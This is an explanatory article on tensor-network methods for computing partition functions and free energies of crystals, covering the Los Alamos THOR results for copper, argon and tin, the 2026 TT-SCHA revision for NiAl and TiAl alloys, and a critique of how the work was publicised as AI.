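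Some of the 2019 results support the formula. For 4,000 copper atoms at a fixed volume, Ning and colleagues calculated that the energy rises by 511.8 electronvolts between 300 and 800 K, compared with 511.9 from MD. Ideal springs would have given 517.0. In this case the single line seems to have captured the small anharmonic part as well, unlike the cell model for iron.

Another of their tests provides only weak evidence that the integrals are right. Ning and his coauthors repeated the calculation for C₆₀, the soccer-ball-shaped carbon molecule, with five different atoms. The energy curves along the chosen axes differed a lot, but the internal energies were the same, which they took as confirmation. Equipartition would produce much the same agreement even if the integrals were wrong, because the internal energy hardly depends on the stiffness. They also used the ratio of two partition functions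 to estimate how often C₆₀ takes a slightly different shape. This estimate, which does depend on Z, was about 6 percent at 2,500 K and agreed only qualitatively with earlier simulations.

A calculation without random sampling has an advantage in computing slopes. *Comparison of two efficient methods for calculating partition functions* (Gong, Ning and colleagues, 2019) tested the direct integral against nested sampling, a Monte Carlo method for estimating Z. Nested sampling needed a 1 percent change in box length to give a usable pressure, because random fluctuations swamped any smaller difference in Z. The direct integral worked with a change of 0.001 percent. For 500 argon atoms, it also needed 20,000 energy evaluations, compared with more than five billion for nested sampling.

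### What depends on identical atoms

Neither the superdiagonal nor the rank-one product requires identical atoms. The superdiagonal arises because any periodic crystal keeps its energy when it moves as a whole, provided the grid has the same spacing for every coordinate. For the rank-one product, a program could calculate separate lines for each of two elements and multiply them, as Ning and his coauthors suggested for mixtures.

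The reduction to one line requires the atoms to be equivalent, which is a stricter condition than belonging to the same element. A missing atom or a surface gives nearby atoms different surroundings, and some pure elements, such as manganese at room temperature, have several kinds of site even in a perfect crystal. Each kind of site needs its own lines. A liquid has no single arrangement of atoms on which to center the grid.

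Neglecting the coupling is also more likely to cause little error when the atoms are identical. When a simple crystal of one element shrinks, its bonds may all stiffen by a similar factor, as they nearly did in iron, and most of the error then does not affect the pressure. In a crystal of two elements, the bonds can stiffen at different rates. Alexandrov and Petsev found in 2026 that ordered alloys do not fit the earlier description, because the two elements vibrate differently on interlocking sets of sites.

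The free energy is more sensitive to the error in a rank-one approximation. Deciding which of two structures of the same element is stable requires comparing their free energies at the same temperature and pressure. The approximation neglects some coupling in both structures, and the resulting errors cancel only if they are equal. The transition between the two forms of tin is therefore a more demanding test than the energy or pressure of a single crystal.

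## Results for copper, argon and tin, and how they were reported

Truong and colleagues posted their results as a preprint in May 2025, and *Physical Review Materials* published the paper on 27 August. They tested their method on crystals of copper, argon and tin and compared each result with molecular dynamics. Both methods used the same interatomic potential for each crystal, so the comparison tests whether the tensor train gives the right integral for that potential, not whether the potential describes the real material. Both methods also treat the atoms as classical particles and leave out the quantum effects that matter in cold crystals.

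| | Copper | Argon | Tin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | tight-binding formula (SMATB) | neural network (HIP-NN) | modified embedded-atom formula (MEAM) |
| Conditions | 8.94, 9.21 and 9.49 g/cm³ | 3.23, 3.35 and 3.48 g/cm³ | 0 to 2 gigapascals, 100 to 600 K |
| Quantity compared | energy and pressure | energy and pressure | boundary between two crystal forms |
| Reference | MD, 20,000 steps of 0.2 femtoseconds | the same | thermodynamic integration, 60,000 steps of 1 femtosecond per run |
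| Rank needed | 1 | 2 | 1 |

### Copper

The copper potential combines a repulsion between neighboring atoms with an attraction that depends on the square root of a sum over each atom's neighbors. The lowest of the three densities is close to that of ordinary copper, and the highest is 6 percent greater.

For the reference, Truong and his coauthors simulated a block of 4 × 4 × 4 unit cells with LAMMPS, a widely used open-source program. Copper's usual unit cell has four atoms, so the block has 256 atoms and 768 coordinates. Each run covered only 4 picoseconds, enough for a copper atom to vibrate about 20 to 30 times, so the averages contain some noise.

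Rank one was sufficient, and the team calls the agreement in energy and pressure excellent. The preprint shows the comparison in plots and gives no numbers for the deviations.

The energy is the easier test because equipartition largely determines it. Alexandrov and Petsev later acknowledged that the energy "hardly depends on the coupling between modes". A rank-one calculation therefore gets it right almost automatically.

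Pressure is a better test of the method, but mainly in how it changes with temperature. Going from one of the three densities to the next raises the pressure of copper with its atoms at rest by four or five gigapascals, and this increase can be calculated without the integral. Heat adds only about 0.7 gigapascals per 100 K, judging from copper's measured stiffness and thermal expansion. The three curves of pressure against temperature would therefore be far apart and in the right order even if the integral were badly wrong.

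### Argon

HIP-NN (Hierarchically Interacting Particle Neural Network) predicts the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. The team trained a HIP-NN model for argon on 425 quantum-chemistry calculations. These used MP2, a method that approximately accounts for the way electrons avoid one another and includes the weak attraction that holds solid argon together.

To decide which arrangements of atoms to calculate, the team used active learning:

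1. Train eight networks on the calculations available so far.
2. Use them to simulate a cluster of up to 40 argon atoms, with a weak force that pulls stray atoms back into a sphere with a radius of 7 ångströms.
3. Stop when the eight predictions of the forces differ too much, with a standard deviation above 0.25 electronvolts per ångström. The networks have then reached an arrangement they have not learned.
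4. Calculate such arrangements with MP2 and add them to the training data.

After 20 rounds the team trained the final network on 80 percent of the data and divided the rest equally between validation and testing.

The test crystals are about twice as dense as solid argon at ordinary pressure. Forty atoms spread evenly through the training sphere would have a density of only 1.85 g/cm³, a little over half that of the crystals, so the crystals may fall outside the range where the network is most accurate. This could make the computed pressures inaccurate for real argon, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the simulation and the tensor train, because both used the same network.

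Rank one was less accurate here than for copper. The second crossing point brought both energy and pressure closer to the MD results at all three densities, though again the preprint gives no numbers. Truong and colleagues attribute the higher rank to the network's energy not being a sum of interactions between pairs of atoms.

This can't be the whole explanation, because rank one was enough for the other two potentials, which are not sums over pairs either. The square root in the copper formula makes the strength of each bond depend on the others, and MEAM contains terms for the angles between bonds. The argon crystals were also far more compressed than the copper ones, which may have contributed. Repeating the argon test at the same densities with a simple pair potential would help separate the two causes, but the preprint doesn't do this. It also doesn't give the distance δ between the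 two crossing points, so it is unclear how much the improvement depends on δ.

### Tin

The third test was to trace the temperatures and pressures at which tin changes between its α and β forms. At ordinary pressure, α-tin, a gray solid with the crystal structure of diamond, is stable below about 13 °C, and β-tin, the familiar white metal, is stable above it. Pressure lowers the transition temperature because β-tin is denser.

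This test depends on the free energy, which a rank-one approximation can easily get wrong. For each form and temperature, the team calculated the Gibbs free energy per atom as

G = (−kT ln Z + PV)/N

and looked for the temperature at which the two forms had the same value. The formula leaves out the contribution of the atoms' velocities, which is equal for both forms at a given temperature and cancels.

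The reference results came from calphy, an open-source program that automates thermodynamic integration. The team ran it at pressures from 0 to 2 gigapascals in steps of 0.05, once starting from each form, for a total of 82 runs. Each run took 10,000 steps to settle and 50,000 to sweep through the temperatures. At each pressure, the temperature at which the two free energies were equal gave one point on the boundary.

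Because the reference needed so many simulations, the team used a MEAM potential instead of a neural network. They chose a version by Ko and colleagues that was already known to reproduce tin's transition temperature well. If the calculated boundary resembles that of real tin, that is mostly because of the potential.

The rank-one boundary is close to the MD boundary, which is the most impressive of the three results. In real tin the transition absorbs about 2 kilojoules per mole, so an error of 0.001 eV per atom in the free-energy difference between the phases would shift the transition temperature by roughly 14 K. To place the boundary within 25 K, the spacing of the team's temperature grid, that error would have to be below about 7 percent of kT. By comparison, the rank-one free energy of a long chain of identical springs is off by 35 percent of kT per coordinate.

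Either the rank-one errors in tin are much smaller than in such a chain, or they are nearly the same in both forms and cancel. The absolute free energies of the two forms, which Calphy calculates, would show which is true, but the preprint contains only the phase boundary. The method would be more likely to work on other materials if the errors are small than if they happen to cancel in tin.

The tensor-train calculation for tin also depended partly on MD simulations, which the team ran to create the initial configuration of each form at a given pressure.

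### Five core hours and "seconds"

Of the three tests, only tin has a published running time. The tensor-train calculation took about 5 core hours and the reference calculation took 2,560, a ratio of 512. A core hour is one processor core working for one hour, so these figures measure total computation, not elapsed time. Truong and colleagues do not say whether the 5 core hours include the preparatory simulations.

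Los Alamos National Laboratory announced in a release on 15 September 2025 that the method reproduced "the best Los Alamos simulations" more than 400 times faster. The laboratory applied this figure to copper, argon and tin together without explaining where it came from. The preprint's timings for tin would justify the figure, but it has no timings for copper or argon. Simulating 256 copper atoms for 4 picoseconds with such a simple potential probably takes a minute or less on one core, so there was no long copper calculation to replace.

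Even so, the new method should also require less computation than MD for copper, because the energies along a line of displacements do not depend on the temperature. A program can calculate 100 of these energies once and reuse them for every temperature, whereas MD requires a new run of 20,000 steps for each temperature. Calculating the pressure requires a second line at a slightly different volume.

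The laboratory also wrote that the computation takes "seconds rather than thousands of hours". The thousands of hours match the entire reference calculation for tin, but its tensor-train version took 5 core hours, or 18,000 core seconds. "Seconds", which also appears in the paper's abstract, makes sense for a single integral. If the team covered 41 pressures and 21 temperatures for both forms, it calculated 1,722 combinations at about ten core seconds each. Going from a thousand hours to ten seconds would be a 360,000-fold speedup, so the two claims in the release cannot refer to the same comparison.

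The factor of 512 also depends on how precise the MD reference is. The random error in MD is inversely proportional to the square root of the run length, so allowing twice the noise makes each run a quarter as long and lowers the ratio to 128, while halving the noise raises it to 2,048. The error of the rank-one approximation stays the same in either case. Simulations can also trace a boundary with less computation. Once physicists have one point on it, they can use the Clausius–Clapeyron equation to calculate the slope from the volumes and energies of the two forms, which they get from ordinary simulation averages, and follow the line from there.

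A more serious gap is the lack of any comparison with lattice dynamics. This older standard technique calculates a crystal's coupled vibrations from the forces between its atoms, without random sampling, and usually takes far less computation than thermodynamic integration. Alexandrov and Petsev themselves describe a refined version of it as the alternative to simulation for crystals. The published speedup is relative to a general method that can also handle liquids and strongly disordered solids. Nobody has shown that the 2025 method is faster or more accurate than lattice dynamics for a perfect crystal.

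For their later work on alloys, Alexandrov and Petsev took their reference figures for compute from the simulation logs. They report a ratio between 420 and 500 for one run of their revised method, but between 140 and 165 for the three runs they average for their main results.

### The THOR name and the code

The name THOR never appears in the preprint. The titles of the preprint and the journal paper both refer to "tensor networks". Truong and colleagues changed the abstract only slightly for the journal, for instance by adding that the copper and argon calculations were at pressures of gigapascals. In its release, however, the laboratory presented the paper as a result of "THOR AI", a framework for both configurational integrals and partial differential equations. The name therefore covers more than the method in the paper, and evidence for one use of the framework does not support the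 other.

The release directs readers to the THOR Project on GitHub. According to Intelligibberish's *THOR AI Solves 100-Year-Old Physics Problem 400x Faster* (2026), the repository contains implementations in Fortran, MATLAB and Python under the BSD-3 license, which allows anyone to use and modify them. To reproduce the three tests, researchers would also need the potentials, grids and settings, and the article does not mention whether the repository includes these.

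### How a fast calculation became a solved problem

The laboratory headed its release with the claim that the framework "cracks a 100-year-old physics challenge", and the University of New Mexico published nearly the same text a day later. In both, Truong says the work replaces "century-old simulations and approximations" with "a first-principles calculation".

The integral is more than a century old, since Josiah Willard Gibbs published his formulation of statistical mechanics in 1902, but the simulation methods are newer. Nicholas Metropolis and his coworkers introduced their Monte Carlo method at Los Alamos in 1953, and molecular dynamics followed later that decade. "First-principles" is also misleading here, because materials scientists normally use the term for calculations that start from quantum mechanics, without parameters fitted to the material. All three tests used potentials with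 fitted parameters, although for argon and tin researchers had fitted them to the results of quantum calculations.

In the university's release, Petsev goes further and says that tensor networks offer a new standard "against which other approaches can be benchmarked". But the published tests used MD as the standard for checking the tensor train. The tensor train's error also has no known bound, so the method is not yet suited to benchmarking others.

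The story reached a much wider public in March 2026 through articles that drew on the September text. The headline of Intelligibberish's 26 March article said that THOR had solved the problem. The article attributed Petsev's remark about computing times longer than the age of the universe to Alexandrov. It also said that the framework depends on machine-learning models of the atoms, although two of the three tests used ordinary formulas. SciTechDaily also repeated Truong's statement about century-old simulations, but linked it to the journal paper, dated August 2025.

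The remark about the age of the universe compares the tensor train with a full grid, which nobody uses for this purpose, while the 400-fold speedup compares it with simulations that people use. The integral was within reach before THOR, though readers who see both figures in one article can easily conclude otherwise. Thermodynamic integration gives the free energy, and ln Z follows directly from that. Physicists have been able to obtain Z this way for simple crystals since Frenkel and Ladd published their method in 1984, with a statistical error that longer runs reduce. The tin test relied on this approach for its reference.

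In the paper, Truong and colleagues limit their method to crystals of identical atoms and are optimistic that further study of the symmetries will allow them to extend it. The method does not cover liquids, glasses or melting, which requires the free energy of the liquid. The September release names copper, argon and tin but omits the restriction to identical atoms. Intelligibberish specifies that the framework handles only crystalline solids, then predicts that a technique that works for these three materials is "likely to generalize well". Eight months later, Alexandrov and Petsev reported that the method does not give reliable pressures for two ordered alloys.

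### Independent work

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no independent tests of the copper, argon and tin results and no published comments on the paper. The rank-one part would be easy to check with LAMMPS and a free energy from thermodynamic integration. The most detailed later assessment is by Alexandrov and Petsev, both co-authors of the original paper.

In *Statistical mechanics in continuous space with tensor network methods*, Park, Begušić and colleagues (2026) at the California Institute of Technology applied tensor networks to a related problem, calculating the partition function of hard disks that move in a plane and cannot overlap. They divided the plane into small cells, each with room for at most one disk, whereas the Los Alamos method gives each atomic coordinate its own core. A cell has 37 possible states, because it can be empty or hold a disk at any of 36 grid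 points, and the network links each cell to its neighbors. The calculation does not need a known arrangement of the particles to start from, so it can describe a fluid as well as a crystal.

In most cases the densities converged to those from Monte Carlo simulation, though slowly near the freezing transition. The computation needed for the free energy grew in proportion to the system's area, while the computation needed by the Wang–Landau algorithm, a Monte Carlo method, grew almost exponentially. Park and colleagues have so far shown this only in two dimensions and for disks with short-range interactions. They expect the approach to extend to three dimensions and are working on longer-range forces.

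## Ordered alloys and the 2026 revision of the method

The 2025 method covers crystals of identical atoms, but most metals used in engineering are alloys. In November 2026 Alexandrov and Petsev applied it to two alloys in which each element has its own fixed sites. They found its pressures unreliable and replaced most of the method. In the paper, both list only the University of New Mexico as their affiliation and report no funding. They prepared it with help from Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model from Anthropic.

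In nickel aluminide (NiAl), each atom sits at the center of a cube of eight atoms of the other element. In γ-titanium aluminide (TiAl), layers of titanium and aluminum alternate. The calculations for both alloys use embedded-atom potentials, which sum an energy for each pair of atoms and an embedding energy for each atom. The embedding energy depends on the electron density that neighboring atoms contribute at the atom's position.

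### Good energies and wrong pressures

The easy test for NiAl and TiAl, as for copper, used rank one and temperatures from 100 to 800 K. The 2025 method gave energies within 1 meV per atom for NiAl and 3 meV per atom for TiAl.

The calculated pressure of TiAl was 1 to 2 percent too high. For NiAl, the error was −6 to −7 percent when each coordinate moved one atom along one axis, and +14 to +16 percent when each coordinate was a normal mode, a collective pattern of vibration. Normal modes fully account for the spring-like part of the forces between atoms, so the larger error must come from the part that is not spring-like.

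A theorem in the paper shows how a calculation can get the energy right but the pressure wrong. If the atoms of NiAl moved on ideal springs, separate integrals for nickel and aluminum would give exactly the right energy but omit 0.095 gigapascals of pressure at 100 K, about 14 percent of the total. The coupling between the elements is strong because all of an atom's nearest neighbors belong to the other element.

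### Why a higher rank did not help

The usual remedy for a poor rank-one approximation is a higher rank. Alexandrov and Petsev tried this on 54 atoms of NiAl at 300 K, letting the program search for its own crossing points, or pivots. With single-atom coordinates the calculation diverged at every rank. With normal modes it improved, but not enough:

| TT rank | Error in pressure | Condition number | Core seconds |
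|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.5% | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | +2.9% | 1,600 | 182 |
| 4 | +2.2% | 26,000 | 935 |
| 6 | +2.0% | 510,000 | 2,124 |

The condition number measures how much small errors can grow when the program inverts the matrix of pivot entries. At 510,000, an error of one part in a million can become an error of about one half. The number rises because each new pivot adds little information beyond the earlier ones, which makes the matrix nearly singular.

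High ranks are hard to avoid in these coordinates. Normal modes remove the strong coupling through the springs, but every pair of modes remains weakly coupled, and the 159 modes of the 54 atoms form more than 12,000 pairs. For the simplest kind of coupling, a product of two variables, the paper proves that the rank at a link can be as large as the number of variables on its smaller side, which is 79 at the middle link. The Boltzmann factor is the exponential of the sum of all these terms, and the rank it needs grows with their number.

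Errors affect the pressure most because it is calculated from the small difference between the values of ln Z at two nearby volumes. When the program kept the same pivots at every volume, the errors mostly cancelled, but the pressure was still 2 to 4 percent too high. When it chose new pivots at each volume, results from different random starts varied by 4 to 15 percent. A Monte Carlo average based on the same normal modes agreed with molecular dynamics to within 0.3 percent, so the errors came from the tensor train.

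The team also compared the rank-4 train with the function it was meant to represent, at 200 points drawn from the region that matters for the integral. The relative error was between 0.82 and 1.00, where a train equal to zero everywhere would have an error of 1. The integral was nearly correct even though the train hardly resembled the integrand.

### A harmonic crystal that follows the temperature

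The new method, TT-SCHA, starts from the self-consistent harmonic approximation (SCHA) instead of building a tensor train for the Boltzmann factor. SCHA, which goes back to work by Hooton in 1955 and Werthamer in 1970, replaces the crystal with a network of ideal springs, whose free energy has an exact formula. The stiffness of the springs is the curvature of the true potential, averaged over the positions the atoms reach at the given temperature. Those positions depend on the springs, so the program has to find both together.

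A one-variable example, not taken from the paper, illustrates this with U = ½x² + x⁴/6 and kT = 1. The curvature is 1 + 2x², which is 1 at the bottom of the well. With a spring of stiffness 1, x² averages 1 and the average curvature is 3. With a stiffness of 3, x² averages ⅓ and the average curvature is 1.67. Using each average curvature as the next stiffness then gives 2.2 and 1.91, and the values converge to 2. At a stiffness of 2, x² averages ½ and the average curvature is 1 + 2 × ½ = 2, so the stiffness stops changing.

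The free energy of the springs alone is not the answer, because the true potential differs from theirs. The Gibbs–Bogoliubov inequality turns it into an upper bound:

F ≤ F_springs + ⟨U − U_springs⟩,

where the brackets stand for the average over the motion of the springs. The self-consistent springs are those at which a small change in stiffness no longer changes the bound. In the example, the results are:

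| | Free energy | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Spring fitted to the bottom of the well | −0.919 | −0.208 |
| Bound from the self-consistent spring | −0.697 | +0.014 |
| Bound plus fourth-derivative correction | −0.718 | −0.007 |
| Exact | −0.711 | 0 |

TT-SCHA ends with a series of corrections for effects that the spring model omits. The largest correction grows with the square of the temperature and uses the averaged third derivatives of the potential, which describe, for instance, how a bond resists compression more than stretching. Three further corrections grow with the cube of the temperature and combine third and fourth derivatives. The corrected result is no longer an upper bound, as the example shows.

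For 128 atoms of NiAl at 800 K, thermodynamic integration put the true free energy 299.5 ± 2.9 meV below the bound. The third-derivative correction accounts for 268.0 meV of this difference and the other three corrections together for 25.1 meV, which leaves 6.3 meV unaccounted for across the whole cell. The three smaller corrections have to be computed together because they largely cancel; for TiAl at the same temperature, they are −23.9, +62.8 and −58.6 meV.

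### What the tensor train still does

Every quantity in this scheme is an average over a bell-shaped distribution, and most of these averages involve few variables. A pair term depends only on the relative motion of two atoms, which three variables describe. An ordinary grid with 24 points per axis (13,824 points in total) is enough to compute it, and NiAl needs only 336 such grids.

The embedding energy is harder because it depends on all the neighbors at once. The program first separates the part proportional to the electron density, which behaves like a sum of pair terms. The remainder depends on hundreds of coordinates. For the 128-atom cell, the full tensor for this remainder would have about 10²⁶⁹ entries, while the tensor train holds about 70,000 numbers at rank 6.

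Unlike the Boltzmann factor, the density is almost a sum of single-variable functions in suitable coordinates, which keeps its rank low. The remainder is roughly the square of that sum's deviation from its average, and such a square has TT rank 3. The first five coordinates account for at least about 97 percent of the sum's variation.

The program can also use the tensor train to compute average derivatives without differentiating. If x has a standard normal distribution, then ⟨f″⟩ = ⟨(x² − 1)f⟩. For example, both sides equal 12 when f is x⁴. Because x² − 1 depends on a single variable, the program can multiply it into one core and sum the train as usual.

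To find good pivots, the program first multiplies the function by the square root of the bell curve's weights. In a test without these weights, the search for pivots favored extreme displacements that the atoms almost never reach, and the average came out more than seven times too large. With the weights, rank 3 was enough to bring the average within the error of a Monte Carlo check.

The complete calculation has six steps:

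1. Set the springs to the curvature of the potential at the perfect lattice.
2. Work out from the springs and the temperature how the atoms move relative to one another.
3. Average the curvature over this motion, with grids for the pair terms and tensor trains for the remainder.
4. Use the result as the new springs, and repeat from step 2 until they stop changing.
5. Calculate the bound and add the corrections.
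6. Repeat at volumes 1 percent smaller and larger to get the pressure, and at several temperatures to get the entropy and energy.

The tensor train's contribution is therefore small. In NiAl at 300 K, the part it represents accounts for about 0.5 percent of the average stiffness and 0.7 percent of the pressure. It is still needed for the intended accuracy, because leaving it out changes the free energy of NiAl by 0.4 to 0.7 meV per atom between 600 and 1,000 K, and the pressure by 66 to 120 megapascals.

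### An infinite crystal at a fixed cost

In a perfect crystal of NiAl, all nickel atoms have the same surroundings, and so do all aluminum atoms, so the program needs averages around only one atom of each kind and the springs connecting that atom to others up to five lattice spacings away. The program then uses a Fourier transform to calculate the correlated motion of the neighbors from the crystal's waves. Each wave requires only a six-by-six matrix because the repeating unit has two atoms. The number of atoms determines only how many waves the program includes.

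Finding the self-consistent springs took 70 seconds on one core for 1,024 atoms, 72 seconds for 65,536 and 81 seconds for 524,288. An earlier version of the code, which stored the spring between every pair of atoms, took 1,183 seconds for 1,024 atoms. The pressure stopped changing noticeably once the system had about 1,000 atoms.

For the corrections, sums over waves become integrals in six or nine dimensions. Alexandrov and Petsev tried cross interpolation on one of the nine-dimensional integrals, but the rank stayed as large as the grid. They instead used evenly spread points, shifted by random amounts that were then kept fixed. The results are reproducible but have a numerical error of about 0.2 percent for the third-derivative term and 1 to 2 percent for parts of the smaller terms. Because the shifts were chosen randomly, the abstract's phrase "without random sampling" is slightly too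 strong.

### Comparison with 65,536 simulated atoms

For the main test, the team simulated 65,536 atoms of each alloy at five temperatures from 600 to 1,000 K. They obtained the free energy at 600 K by thermodynamic integration from an Einstein crystal and followed it to higher temperatures through the simulated energy. The table gives the largest differences, using the mean of three TT-SCHA runs:

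| | NiAl | TiAl |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy (meV per atom) | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Energy (meV per atom) | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Pressure (megapascals) | 20 | 6 |
| Simulation cost (core seconds) | 463,000 | 411,000 |
| Cost of one TT-SCHA run (core seconds) | 1,110 | 830 |
| Cost ratio, one run | 420 | 500 |
| Cost ratio, three runs | 140 | 165 |

The free energies are very close, but TT-SCHA's are lower than the reference by 0.11 to 0.13 meV per atom at every temperature for both alloys. Noise does not explain this offset, because the reference at 600 K has a statistical error of only 0.004 meV. For scale, an error of 0.13 meV per atom in the free-energy difference between tin's two forms would move the transition temperature between them by only about 2 K.

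The calculated pressure of NiAl is too low by 5 megapascals at 600 K and by 20 at 1,000 K, where the total is about 2,470. Adding a rough estimate of the next terms in the series would remove more than half of the error, but the authors consider its cause unknown. In a separate comparison with 1,024 simulated atoms from 100 to 800 K, where the rank-one method failed, TT-SCHA was within 0.5 percent for NiAl and 0.2 percent for TiAl.

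The ratios of computing time apply only to this task. TT-SCHA took 1.4 to 3.2 times as long as molecular dynamics to calculate the pressure of 1,024 atoms at one temperature. For the free energy of 128 atoms of NiAl, a simulation needed about 0.5 core hours and the tensor train 0.3, which the authors say is not a speed advantage. As with tin, the large ratios depend on how precise the reference is. A free-energy simulation that only had to be accurate to 0.13 meV could be about a thousand times shorter, not counting the time it takes to settle.

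Two comparisons with published work used the same TiAl potential. Between 400 and 1,000 K, the crystal expanded by 1.04 percent in TT-SCHA and 1.05 percent in an earlier Monte Carlo calculation. The elastic constants, which measure stiffness against different deformations, matched published values to within 1 gigapascal. Alexandrov and Petsev calculated these constants from a static lattice without the tensor train, so the match confirms that they implemented the potential correctly but does not test the new method.

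### An error in the simulations

The comparison also exposed a fault in the simulations. For 128 atoms of NiAl at 800 K, two simulation methods gave free energies 15 meV per cell apart, with the tensor-train result in between. To find out which was wrong, the team ran both on a version of the crystal with ideal springs, whose free energy they could calculate exactly.

The molecular dynamics result was 16 meV too high. The simulation used a thermostat that gives the atoms random kicks, and an option that subtracts the same average kick from every atom regardless of its mass. In a crystal of heavy nickel and light aluminum, this upsets the balance between kicks and friction. The other method, a form of Monte Carlo, also gave wrong results for the ideal springs because its fixed path length matched the rhythm of some vibrations.

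With both faults corrected, the two methods agreed with each other on the real potential, and their results were 3.3 ± 1.5 meV per cell below the TT-SCHA result. This gives some support to Petsev's 2025 suggestion that tensor networks could serve as a benchmark, although locating the fault required a crystal with a known answer.

### What is proved and what is measured

The paper proves that the split of the embedded-atom energy is exact, that the averages follow exactly from the cores of a given train, and that one atom of each kind is enough. It also proves that if each repetition multiplies the distance to the final answer by at most L, where L is less than 1, the final error in the springs is at most the error of a single step divided by 1 − L. In practice L is about 0.09, which limits the final error to about a tenth more than that of a single step, but this value of L is measured, not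 proved.

The low rank of the embedding remainder is also a numerical finding. There is no proof that the series of corrections converges, and it may improve for a few terms and then get worse. As a safeguard, the authors check that the three smaller terms stay well below the third-derivative term. The ratio was 0.08 for NiAl at 600 K and 0.13 at 1,000 K, and they make no claim for cases where it is not small.

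Results also depend on the pivots from which the search starts, even though the calculation avoids the statistical noise of a simulation. With different random starting pivots, the pressure typically varied by 2.4 megapascals for NiAl and 3.5 for TiAl, and by up to 8.9 at single points. Neither more sweeps nor a higher rank reliably reduced this variation, so the team averaged three runs. The scatter is worse for elastic constants, which are second derivatives of the free energy. At 1,000 K a single run was uncertain by up to about 5 gigapascals, and the team needed to average nine runs.

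TT-SCHA describes small vibrations around one crystal structure, well below the melting point. Alexandrov and Petsev exclude melting, phase transitions and defects that strongly displace the atoms around them. The revision therefore cannot replace Truong and colleagues' calculation of tin's phase boundary.

The 2026 revision has been tested on only two potentials, and the argument for low rank covers only the embedded-atom form. Of the three potentials from 2025, copper's has this form, but the angle-dependent potential for tin and the neural network for argon do not. Extending the method to neural networks would be especially useful because many researchers now rely on them for accurate energies, but these networks generally have no simple pair part to separate.

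### Sampling the same averages

Most users of SCHA estimate its averages by random sampling. They draw crystal configurations with displaced atoms from the distribution defined by the springs, calculate the energy and forces for each, and adjust the springs. *The Stochastic Self-Consistent Harmonic Approximation* (2021) presents a program for this that also includes the quantum motion of the nuclei, which TT-SCHA leaves out. The program can also adjust the crystal structure to minimize the free energy, and researchers have used it for superconducting hydrides and thermoelectric materials.

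Alexandrov and Petsev compared the two ways of averaging on their own alloys. The average stiffness from 40,000 samples still had 1.5 percent noise, and the tensor-train result agreed with it within that noise. The total pressures differed by no more than 0.15 percent, with one exception. Sampling did worse on the third-derivative contribution to the pressure, where its estimates scattered by up to 20 percent around the smooth tensor-train curve.

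The tensor train therefore helps most with small corrections and with differences between nearby volumes. Sampling is more flexible because it needs only energies and forces, from any source. Building the trains for the 54-atom cell took about 1.5 million evaluations of the embedding function, which is easy with a tabulated formula but infeasible if each evaluation requires a quantum-mechanical calculation.

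### Building the integrand one interaction at a time

Integral decimation, which Grimm and colleagues published in the journal *Quantum* in 2026, also gives absolute free energies from a tensor train but does not use pivots. If the energy is a sum of interactions, the Boltzmann factor is a product with one factor for each interaction, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. The program starts with a train that equals 1 everywhere, multiplies in one factor at a time, and rounds after each step.

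This avoids the search for a narrow peak and the nearly singular pivot matrices. The cores are continuous functions rather than lists of grid values, so the program can calculate derivatives from formulas instead of estimating them from two nearby results. Grimm and colleagues tested the method on the chiral XY model, a row of rotating arrows in which the interaction between neighbors favors a certain angle between them. The free energy matched solutions from an established exact technique to whatever precision they chose.

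The method has so far worked on one-dimensional problems. The rank after rounding grows with coupling strength and near phase transitions. Interactions in a three-dimensional crystal form closed loops, which a single chain represents poorly. Grimm and Eaves study networks with loops in *Stochastic Path Compression for Spectral Tensor Networks on Cyclic Graphs* (2026). NiAl would pose a further difficulty because each embedding energy depends on 88 neighbors at once and does not split into factors with a few variables each.

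Neither integral decimation nor TT-SCHA can yet model a material as it freezes. Park and colleagues' network of small cells comes closer. Their two-dimensional disks in a closed box changed from liquid to crystal as the density rose, although the walls kept them from forming the hexagonal pattern of a large crystal.

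## The case for calling tensor methods AI at the national laboratories

Los Alamos National Laboratory presents all of this work as artificial intelligence, from analyzing tumors to calculating the pressure of copper. But in their papers, the researchers usually call it machine learning when they analyze data and numerical methods when they solve equations.

### From machine learning to "Super Intelligence"

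Los Alamos called its tensor methods machine learning before it called them AI. A 2018 laboratory report, *Non-negative Tensor Factorization for Robust Exploratory Big-Data Analytics*, calls for a new generation of machine-learning methods to explore large data sets. *Unsupervised Machine Learning Methods for Feature Extraction* (Vesselinov, 2019) explains the advantage of unsupervised learning. Supervised learning needs examples that people have already sorted, so a program trained on pictures of cats and dogs cannot recognize a horse. Unsupervised learning extracts hidden features without such categories, so it can find something nobody knew to look for.

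In March 2021, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2021) announced SmartTensors as an "unsupervised AI platform", although the project that funded it had "Unsupervised Machine Learning" in its title. The change in wording was small, since most people consider machine learning a branch of AI.

Los Alamos National Laboratory stretched the term much further in May 2024, when it credited the neutron solver to "artificial intelligence methods", specifically data science and machine learning, although the solver has no data to learn from. The laboratory's undated web page *Unsupervised AI for Big-Data Analytics* also lists differential equations and integrals among the applications of SmartTensors, alongside text mining and genomics. However, the paragraph headed "Partial Differential Equations" discusses the large volume of data from social media and connected devices and does not mention equations.

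The name "THOR AI" followed in September 2025. The laboratory's release calls Boian Alexandrov a "senior AI scientist" and emphasizes that the framework works with machine-learned potentials. In the paper, Truong and colleagues call their method a tensor network approach and use the term "machine learning" for the potentials, not the integration.

By November 2026 the laboratory's website listed this release under the topic "Super Intelligence". The term comes from the White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must use it in place of "artificial intelligence" in letters, press statements, websites and reports, but old rules, contracts and grants are exempt, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). Some agencies still use "AI", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence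 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). One Los Alamos technology page places the same product in the sector "SI/ML" and the portfolio "Software and AI".

Outside the government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, and nobody claims that a method of evaluating integrals is one. The new topic on the THOR release is probably just a renamed category.

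### What the legal definition covers

The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever US law already defines as AI, so the legal definition still applies. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Such a system perceives a real or virtual environment, turns its perceptions into a model through automated analysis, and uses the model to work out options for information or action. The chapter defines machine learning as "an application of artificial intelligence" in which a system learns and improves from data or experience without explicit programming. The laboratory used the same phrase to explain machine learning in its release about neutrons.

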